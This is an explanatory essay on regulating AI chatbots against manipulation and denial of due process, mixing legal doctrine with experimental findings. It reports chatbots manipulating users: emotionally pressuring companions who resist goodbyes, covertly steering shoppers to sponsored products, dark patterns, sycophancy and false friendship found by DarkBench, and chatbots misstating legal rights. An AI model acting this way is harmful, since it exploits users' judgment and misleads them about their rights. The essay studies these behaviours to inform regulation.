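# Regulating AI Chatbots Against Manipulation and Denial of Due Process

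## What chatbot manipulation and due process mean

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is software that converses with a person in text or speech. Companies and public agencies use chatbots to sell products, give advice, answer complaints and announce decisions. Lawmakers worry that chatbots can manipulate people by steering them into choices that serve the chatbot's owner at their expense. They also worry that chatbots can get in the way of a fair hearing, which is part of due process, the legal name for the procedures a government owes people before it takes something from them. Both ideas predate chatbots and come from moral philosophy, behavioural economics and constitutional law, so unsettled questions in those fields also affect rules for chatbots.

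### Who stands behind a chatbot

The original chatbot, Eliza, dates from 1964 and followed strict rules. One of its techniques, called Doctor, repeated part of the user's question in the answer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) recalls that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Most newer chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of human writing and compose replies by predicting one small piece of text at a time. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that human-like qualities often emerge from this process even when nobody designed them, and that developers may be unable to control them fully.

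The developer makes the underlying model or system, and the deployer offers it to customers or citizens. Sometimes one firm does both, as with Meta's celebrity chatbots of September 2023, which ran on Meta's own model, Llama 2. Often the two are separate. Krook mentions a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself, which was built on GPT-J, an open-source model that anyone may download and adapt. The fault in such a case could lie in the model, in the deployer's instructions to it, or in both. Teo and colleagues find that neither American nor European law makes clear enough who is responsible for harm from companion chatbots, which sustain an ongoing, human-like relationship with a user. Control is similarly divided when a bank or benefits office rents a model. The deployer controls the instructions, the sales targets and the customer's file, but it did not train the model.

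Consumers meet chatbots in three roles, and a single conversation can include all three. The chatbot may act as a seller or adviser, recommending a phone contract or answering a question about a mortgage. It may handle complaints, such as a report of a double charge, and fix the problem, pass it on, or do neither. It may also tell people about decisions, such as an insurer refusing their claim or an agency ending their benefit, and they may have no way of knowing whether a human or another program decided.

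### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She persuades them if she argues that shoppers stay out later on long days, so late shifts will bring more commission. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion, because the staff can turn it down. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, because that leaves only one acceptable option. If she makes the same threat without the authority to carry it out, she deceives them. Manipulation needs neither force nor falsehood. In the paper's example, one partner in a couple's disagreement tries to wear down the other's resolve by casually mentioning an unrelated matter from the week before that the other still feels guilty about.

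These philosophers consider manipulation distinctive because its influence is hidden. People who are coerced know exactly why they acted, but people who are manipulated do not, because the influence worked outside their awareness or kept them from becoming aware of it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, such as a cognitive bias or a passing mood, and targeting one individual's weakness makes the manipulation worse, but only the hidden influence is strictly necessary. By this definition, nearly all deception counts as manipulation, but much manipulation uses only true statements, carefully framed. Krook compares definitions from medicine, politics and law, finds them in dispute, and identifies deception or trickery as their common element. A statute limited to that element would miss manipulation that works by framing true statements.

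The harm from manipulation is partly financial. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats the damage to autonomy as deeper, because victims act on someone else's reasons while believing those reasons are their own.

Manipulation poses a practical problem for lawmakers. Like deception, it happens only if it succeeds, so proving it means proving what went on in the victim's mind. Susser and colleagues therefore focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator can judge a practice by its design and likely effect, without reconstructing each customer's thoughts.

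### Manipulation as a business method

In 1999, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined "market manipulation" for the ways companies exploit consumers' cognitive limits. The standard example is a price of $9.99, which shoppers see as closer to $9 than to $10. Hanson and Kysar also argued that competition drives the practice, since a firm that declines to exploit a bias may lose out to one that does. Ryan Calo, a law professor who came to the subject through economics, calls the practice "nudging for profit" in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). A nudge is a change in how choices appear that shifts behaviour without removing any option.

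Calo adds an account of what happens when consumers buy through technology that someone else designed. The firm can record everything they do, shape every part of the encounter, choose when to approach them, and learn which kind of pitch works on each person. In the research he describes on persuasion profiling, a shopper who follows the crowd sees toothpaste advertised as a best-selling item, while one who fears missing out sees the words "while supplies last." Good salespeople have always read their customers, and mass marketing has long been automated. Calo worries about the combination, which he calls the systemization of the personal.

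He wrote before large language models existed and conceded that he was partly speculating. He had little evidence that firms would do this: a patent application for advertising based on behavioural economics, a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people, and the economic incentive. He also conceded that older market manipulation costs most consumers only a little at a time. Still, his description closely fits a sales chatbot. The salesperson in his account cannot change her appearance to win trust and knows little beyond what the customer reveals, whereas a chatbot can change its tone from one sentence to the next and its deployer can give it the customer's whole purchase history. The technologist Louis Rosenberg has called this live, adaptive version "the manipulation problem".

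Calo sees a warning sign when a firm personalizes at scale and its interests diverge from the customer's, as when a florist raises the price for a customer because he knows she has just had a fight with her spouse. Calo does not object to personalization alone, such as a website that helps visitors by adjusting to their eyesight. Regulators can observe what a firm stands to gain more easily than they can observe a state of mind. Many cases remain borderline, however, because buyer and seller disagree about price in every sale. Calo accepts this and replies that courts already draw such lines when they decide whether a contract term is unconscionable or an influence undue.

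### Whether manipulation must be hidden or intended

Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle defines manipulating people as pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what these ideally should be, which can be done openly, as when Satan tempts Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill also counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. Moti Gorin imagines an employee who openly tries to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse to beat them to a promotion.

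Susser and colleagues divide pressure that the target recognizes into two kinds. If the target cannot resist it, it is coercion. If the target could resist but gives in anyway, bad reasons have persuaded them, and the decision remains their own. This division may be too simple. It classifies guilt trips as persuasion, which Susser and colleagues describe as generally acceptable, and it offers little to a customer who knows what the chatbot is doing but gives in at the tenth plea.

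Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects on different grounds. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, and he doubts that anyone can say what must be disclosed for an influence not to be hidden. Susser and colleagues think a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs need not explain the psychology that makes them work. People rely on generally sound assumptions about why things are in front of them, and anyone can guess what the warning is for. It would become a hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there so that smokers would take up drinking. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Customers expect a shop's assistant to push the shop's goods, but when an adviser that presents itself as neutral recommends whatever pays the highest commission, their assumption about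 its motives is wrong.

Much regulation depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden, which is disputed. If it does, disclosure should prevent most of it, but if manipulation can happen in the open, the law needs to limit the conduct itself.

Intent is the harder condition to apply to software. Susser and colleagues require it, reasoning that people expect accidental influences on their choices but not deliberate meddling. But suppose a deployer rewards its chatbot for every renewed subscription, and the system learns by trial and error to make customers anxious. Nobody wrote that tactic, and perhaps nobody at the company has noticed it, so a strict intent requirement would excuse the company. Teo and colleagues similarly observe that human-like traits appear without deliberate design. The standard for manipulative practices handles such cases better because it is based on what a reasonable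 person should have expected. Krook argues that firms can readily foresee the problems of these products, citing the thousands of hours Meta spent testing its chatbots before launch. A rival philosophical account drops the hiddenness condition and defines manipulation as careless influence, which would describe a company that never asked how its chatbot made its sales.

The safest legal definition of manipulation seems to be a broad one, covering influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. Concealment and intent are then evidence of manipulation or grounds for a heavier penalty. The definition also covers dark patterns, the designer Harry Brignull's term for interfaces that work against their users.

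### What due process requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The decision sets out the parts of a full procedure, starting with timely notice that explains the agency's reasons. Recipients must be able to present evidence and arguments, confront adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. These last duties require a record, because without one nobody could check the decision against the evidence.

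Few decisions call for all of this. The test for how much process is due comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ceased. He disputed this by letter, and the payments stopped all the same. He could have had a hearing afterwards; he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first. The Court weighed three factors:

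1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. On the first factor, it judged that losing disability benefits would likely cause less hardship than losing welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and a claimant who eventually won would receive back payment. It granted that the hardship could still be significant, since a final decision took more than a year. On the second, it reasoned that an oral hearing would prevent few errors, because these cases depend mostly on doctors' written reports, and claimants could learn the agency's reasons, have a representative inspect the file and reply in writing.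 On the third, it found that hearings on demand would cost a great deal.

The test roughly weighs costs against benefits, and it can favor or count against the use of chatbots. It does not require a conversation with a human being, and the Court accepted questionnaires and letters. But the Constitution does require an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", which an exchange of messages does not provide if nobody with power over the outcome ever considers them. Automation may also make it harder for the government to argue that explaining a decision is too expensive, since software may be able to explain it cheaply. Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" examines more broadly how these guarantees fare when software makes the decisions.

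### Why companies owe no constitutional hearing

Constitutional due process restrains only governments, a limit lawyers call the state action doctrine. In October 1971 the Metropolitan Edison Company cut off the electricity of Catherine Jackson, a resident of York, Pennsylvania, for non-payment. She sued because the company had not given her a hearing. The company was privately owned, but it resembled a government more than most businesses do because it held a state-regulated monopoly on an essential service. Time magazine reported that the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in 1974 that the company had no constitutional duty to hear her first. Jurman (1976), in *Constitutional Law*, explains that Pennsylvania's connection with the shut-off was too slight to make the company's conduct the state's own.

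Four years later, a similar dispute ended the other way in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). The Crafts had bought a house with two sets of meters and for about a year received two bills a month. Mrs. Craft tried in good faith to find out why, but the utility's employees could neither give her a satisfactory explanation nor suggest where to turn next. The utility cut off the family's service five times. The Court ruled for the customers, and the Constitution applied because the city owned the utility. Customers who can't get an answer from a company's chatbot are in a similar position to Mrs. Craft, but whether the Constitution protects them depends on who owns the company.

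A private company's duty to follow fair procedure must therefore come from outside the Constitution. *State Action Doctrine*, a legal overview, lists one exception, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery, and adds that legislatures can govern private conduct through statutes and other civil laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is one such law, and it applies to both companies and public bodies. Regulations made under a statute can also govern private conduct. A contract can promise a refund procedure or a right of appeal, though the company usually drafts it. When a public agency uses a chatbot bought from a private vendor, the agency keeps its constitutional duty because the decision is still the government's.

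### One interface, two harms

The case for regulating manipulation and unfair procedure together is that the same chatbot often sells a product and handles disputes about it. A chatbot that persuades a customer to buy an insurance policy may later be the only way to dispute it. In that dispute, the company keeps the advantages that Calo describes in selling. It chose which questions the chatbot can understand, and therefore which complaints a customer can make. It has the transcript of the sale, which the customer may not have saved. Its interests conflict with the customer's over a refund, as they did over the price.

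Each harm can also lead to the other. A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer that no appeal exists has used manipulation to deny the customer a hearing, and a company that blocks complaints is less likely to learn, or to have to admit, that its sales chatbot misleads people. Some remedies address both harms. Calo saw a benefit in the detailed records of digital commerce, which could make fraud easier to detect and reverse. A right to a copy of the conversation would give the customer evidence of the sales pitch and a record for the complaint.

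Manipulation and denial of due process can also occur separately. A benefits agency sells nothing and may have no motive to mislead anyone, but its chatbot can still leave a claimant without reasons or a hearing. A companion chatbot can exploit a lonely user for months without making any decision the user could appeal.

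## How a chatbot manipulates users, and how well it works

A chatbot's operator sets a goal, such as a sale or a longer session. The chatbot then gathers information about the user, tailors a message to them, and uses the reply to write the next one. A helpful shop assistant does much the same, so this process is not manipulative in itself. It becomes manipulative when the messages bypass users' judgment instead of giving them reasons. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much such chatbots can influence purchases, opinions and time spent, nearly always by testing paid volunteers who had little at stake.

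### The influence loop

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with an invented conversation. A customer asks for a leather bag, and the assistant mentions fabric bags that cost slightly more. The customer likes the idea, so the assistant asks about colours and whether they carry a laptop. They do, so it suggests a matching laptop sleeve. When the customer declines, it cites happy reviewers and a limited-time offer, and when they waver, it adds a discount. The customer ends up with a more expensive bag and a sleeve they had not planned to buy.

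Operators usually put their goal in the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users do not normally see. A sentence or two telling the model to promote certain products can be enough.

Training is the more laborious way to make a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A company could train a reward model to predict purchases or time spent in the app instead, and the chatbot would then favor the kinds of replies that had worked on earlier customers.

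Outsiders can also insert goals. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, cite evidence that sellers can shift market share among AI shopping agents by rewording their product descriptions, without the cooperation of the company running the agent.

A chatbot gets information about the user from stored data and from the conversation. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI may draw on past chats to personalize the ads in ChatGPT, Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger ads in Copilot, and Meta may use people's chats with its AI to target ads on its other services. Users also reveal information by answering the chatbot's questions, which look like ordinary help. The customer who mentioned a laptop wanted a bag that would fit it, but the answer also showed the assistant what else it could sell.

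When a user refuses, a chatbot can use the refusal to identify which argument failed. A banner advertisement or pre-ticked box stays the same however visitors react, so they can learn to scroll past it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) points out that a chatbot's dark patterns take shape during the dialogue and are mixed with useful replies, so users cannot know in advance which replies to distrust. Investigators can capture a web page's dark pattern in a screenshot, but a screenshot of one chatbot conversation may not show what other customers read.

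Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation persuades people more than a fixed text. People who talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted their views 2.94 percentage points further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the advantage may come from hearing more arguments rather than from the chatbot adapting to replies.

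### Holding on to users who want to leave

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages before signing off.

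In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye applied emotional pressure. Some chatbots protested that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something they still wanted to say. Others claimed that being left would hurt them, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. This shows that they are avoidable, though the audit cannot show that anyone designed them. Several of the apps offer characters written by users, and a model playing a possessive character may respond possessively to a goodbye without any instruction from the company.

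To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five pressuring replies. All five kept people chatting longer. The most effective reply appealed to curiosity by offering to say one more thing before the user left. People who received it sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye.

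The paper's headline claim that these tactics raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to message counts like these. The difference in time was 98 seconds against 16. People also spent much of the extra conversation trying to end it. In about three quarters of the 250 continued exchanges that De Freitas and colleagues read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Curiosity and anger explained why people carried on, but enjoyment did not, which counts against the defence that users stay because they like the product.

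A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long attachment. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated it. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The curiosity hook did not, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Market pressure may therefore discourage the needy and coercive replies but not the curiosity hook, which is the most effective tactic. The experiments did not follow users for days or weeks, so they do not show whether an extra minute and a half grows into a habit.

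### Steering purchases

In Werner and colleagues' early experiment on consumer choice, participants talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers had told the assistant to promote one product subtly and not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently had it promoted the other product, and 39% did not notice any steering. The 36% figure compares promoting one product with promoting the other, so the effect relative to a neutral assistant would be smaller.

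In the best test since then, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a real catalogue of 5,495 titles. They randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, while the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

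| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made a significant difference, while moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself. The label did not significantly weaken the instruction's effect. All five models behaved alike, which suggests that a shop could get this result from any leading model.

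Qiu and Mei offer a formula that makes the size of the effect precise. They define commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the operator's intervention. The expression is the probability that the user ends up with the product when the operator intervenes, minus the probability without the intervention. In the book experiment the second term is about 20%, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the persuading chatbot's influence was about 41 percentage points. In a real shop the second term is unknown, and only someone able to run the chatbot with and without the commercial instruction could measure it.

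In the transcripts, the models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to the unsponsored books. These caveats and curt descriptions of unsponsored books were the two strongest predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book, ahead of any technique for praising the sponsored one. These are correlations, because the models chose when to use each technique. The models rarely fabricated information outright.

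Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues took this as evidence that participants were convinced, since people who had merely given in should have been more likely to take the dollar. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average list price of $7.40, so many of them probably had no strong preference to overcome.

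Companies have commercial reasons to use such persuasion. OpenAI began a trial of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The same paper tested users' defences against chatbots that recommend sponsored products, and found that a prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This fits the book experiment, since a table gives every option the same space and so makes it harder to undersell the alternatives. However, users have to suspect bias before they ask for a table.

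As of May 2026, the large companies had not publicly gone as far as the experiments. Qiu and Mei found that OpenAI and Microsoft put ads below the chatbot's answer and keep them visibly separate. In some markets, Google also places ads within AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads. No company disclosed an auction for inserting paid content into the text of an answer, although researchers have designed several. The book experiment therefore measures what a shop or platform could do with an instruction that customers cannot see, and it is unknown how many already do this.

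### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale against a control group. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral reframing.

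Training also affected persuasiveness. The reward model added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download, and made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Model size had less effect. Ten times the computing power in training predicted a gain of 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart. A deployer with a modest budget can therefore obtain a persuasive chatbot, and a rule limited to the largest models would not cover it.

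Critics of targeted advertising fear personalization most, and findings on its effect conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who did not have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human, and having them did not help human opponents.

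The 81.2% rise in odds amounted to about a third of a point on the study's five-point scale, and the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalization on a far larger sample and found that personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points out of 100, and never by more than one point. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalized chatbot persuaded people less than one that wasn't personalized, although only 33 people took part. For political opinions, the large study deserves the most weight, and it implies that knowing someone's demographics adds little to persuasion.

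Personalization may matter more in sales than in politics, because a shopper's stated tastes determine which product will appeal and what to say about it, whereas the case for a tax policy is much the same for everyone. In the book experiment, personalization was the only promotional technique that significantly predicted whether people chose a sponsored book. This is again a correlation, and nobody has yet settled the question by randomly giving chatbots customer data or withholding it in a realistic shop.

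### How readily models manipulate

The experiments on purchases show what models can do when instructed. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often models use dark patterns without such instructions. It tested 14 models on 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, and three of those models judged all the answers. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

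Rates for individual categories differed widely from the average. "Sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it for the user, appeared in 79% of the relevant cases. Fostering a false sense of friendship appeared in 77%, bias towards the developer's own brand in 29%, and sycophancy, meaning dishonest agreement with the user, in 13%. Another of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, is a serious fault but seldom involves manipulating the person who asked for it.

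The 48% figure does not estimate the share of ordinary conversations that contain manipulation. The prompts were adversarial, each model answered each prompt once, and there was no user to influence. The models are also several generations old, and Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts of commercial products, where a deployer would put its sales goals. The comparison between developers is more informative. Models from the same company had similar rates, which suggests that the rates depend on training choices the company can change.

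In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear. Another had the hidden goal without those instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

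In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the version given only a hidden goal. On public policy, the two versions changed people's minds about equally, and more than the cards did. On supplements, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards, while the version given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held. Across the experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. An auditor who counts manipulative phrases in transcripts would therefore measure misconduct but not its influence.

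A chatbot can influence people's opinions without being given a goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 British adults that used spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism. People's opinions shifted in a pro-feminist direction even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend. The model flattered nearly everyone, but flattery was not associated with changes of opinion and affected only how people experienced the conversation. The shift came from tendencies the model acquired in training, which the deployer did not choose and might never discover. This kind of influence is hard to fit into any definition of manipulation that requires intent.

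### From the laboratory to the market

Laboratory experiments could overstate how much chatbots sway real customers. The participants had agreed to take part, stayed for the required time and risked at most a small bonus. People choosing a mortgage care more, take longer and ask others. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the effect of personalized GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant on topics where people hold strong opinions, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Akbulut and colleagues did find that people who talked to the chatbot about investments were more likely than those who read cards to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen strategy.

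Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention the most important limit. Few people will volunteer for nine minutes of dense political argument with a machine. That limit protects voters better than customers, who start the conversation themselves to buy something or solve a problem.

Other differences suggest that the effects would be stronger in the market. The book experiment promoted titles at random, whereas a real seller would promote products that suit the customer. The experiment lasted only one session, and its chatbot had only an instruction to work from. A company with millions of conversations could train its chatbot on recorded sales.

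*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared models with human persuaders and found no significant difference on average, though results varied widely between studies. Even a chatbot that only matched a good salesperson would change the market, because one system can talk to every customer at once.

How long an effect must last depends on the goal. A month after the conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect on political opinions remained. A seller needs the customer to stay persuaded only until they pay, or until the return period ends. After their experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points, as roughly one in seven of those who had kept one changed their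 minds.

Most people do not notice when a chatbot steers them. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns, and 80% of them flagged none of the patterns.

Noticing manipulation only partly protects users from it. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, steering was weaker on people who noticed it, but it still worked. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants flagged human-like claims by the chatbot more often than flattery (14% of the time against 4%), yet followed its recommendations at similar rates in both cases. The only kind of warning that lowered compliance did not increase flagging. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be hidden.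 If steering still works on people who recognize it, that supports those who think manipulation can happen openly, and a law that relies on users to detect it will leave many of them unprotected.

Suspicion about a chatbot's motives can still make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A reason to distrust the speaker seems to help people resist persuasion, but customers rarely have one while a shop's chatbot is being useful.

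### Whether accurate facts can manipulate

If models persuade mainly by supplying facts, much of their influence may be legitimate. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with true and relevant facts is not manipulative under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, no matter how many people it persuades.

Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one that was not. They look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. The most persuasive combinations produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate. Users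 cannot check that many claims in a few minutes, so although each claim offers a reason, together they may overwhelm users' judgment.

Selective presentation is harder to judge. A chatbot may say only true things about two books and still mislead by praising one at length and adding a caveat about the other. Human salespeople do this too. By Susser and colleagues' standard, it becomes a hidden influence when the speaker seems neutral but isn't.

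One practical test is whether customers stick with their choice after learning of the commercial goal. Most choices in the book experiment passed this test, since most people who had kept their book still kept it after they found out. But the test is incomplete, because customers who learn that a book was sponsored still don't know what the chatbot left out about the other books, and those omissions were among the best predictors of what they chose.

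## How automated customer service denies fair treatment

Customers usually turn to a service chatbot after something has gone wrong, when the company often already has their money and they want it to admit a mistake. Automated service can fail them by giving them no access to anyone with the power to decide, misstating their rights, issuing decisions without notice or reasons, or leaving no record on which to appeal. A welfare agency that treated recipients this way would risk violating *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The Constitution does not require a private company to give customers a hearing, but its customers can lose money and time in the same way.

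### Nobody who can decide

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, collects consumer complaints about financial companies. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) quotes a person who was trying to refinance a mortgage. The lender could not open the person's credit report because it appeared to be frozen, yet the credit reporting company's website and automated phone line both showed it as unfrozen. For two weeks the customer and the lender tried and failed to reach an employee who could explain the discrepancy. The automated answer may have matched the company's database, but it was useless because the customer was disputing what the database showed.

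Another person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The company's chat repeatedly told them to log in, but they had never had an account. Exchanges that keep returning a customer to the same unhelpful answers, with no way out, are known as doom loops. A third customer was caught in one on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee because they could not reach anyone to take the payment.

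Most of the chatbots in the study worked from menus or keywords. A current language model would probably recognize that someone without an account cannot log in, but it would still need permission to cancel a debt or correct a file. Human agents can lack that permission too, and the CFPB criticizes "highly scripted representatives" along with chatbots. Mrs. Craft, in the *Memphis Light* case, dealt with human employees and still got no answer. A customer with a dispute needs someone with authority over the outcome, and reaching a human does not guarantee that.

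### False statements about rights

Unlike people in a doom loop, people who receive a confident but false answer may not know that they have not been helped. If the answer is that they have no claim, they may never complain. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot misinformed a traveler about claiming a bereavement fare.

New York City's MyCity chatbot made similar mistakes about the law. The city released it in fall 2023 to help business owners check local rules, but Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it told businesses to break the law. When journalists at The Markup tested it in 2024, it wrongly stated that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Wilkins's *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC’s Disastrous AI Chatbot* reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani,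 who took office in 2026, called it "functionally unusable". He decided to shut it down as one of several savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap.

MyCity was a true chatbot, built on a large language model, but it gave advice rather than making decisions. The people with the most to lose from its errors were tenants and workers who had never used it. They would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had led to a landlord's refusal or a missing tip, so a right to complain about the conversation would not have helped them.

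Chatbots can also deprive people of their rights. The CFPB warned banks that a chatbot may not recognize when a customer is invoking a right under federal law. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, for example, a customer generally has 60 days after a statement to report an error, and the bank then usually has ten business days to investigate. Customers rarely cite the rule and instead write that they don't recognize a payment. If the chatbot responds with general advice about reading statements, it has treated a legal notice as a request for information. Language models should handle varied wording better than keyword systems do, but the company deploying the chatbot still has to connect the conversation to the department that investigates.

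### Decisions without notice or reasons

One customer in the CFPB's study complained that a company had acknowledged receiving their money but would neither release nor return it, and had left them to chat with bots. The complaint does not show whether software or an employee decided to hold the money, and the customer had no way to tell.

The best-documented cases of unexplained automated decisions come from government systems that were not chatbots. These cases are relevant to chatbots only because agencies may use chatbots to announce or defend such decisions.

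From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when collection began.

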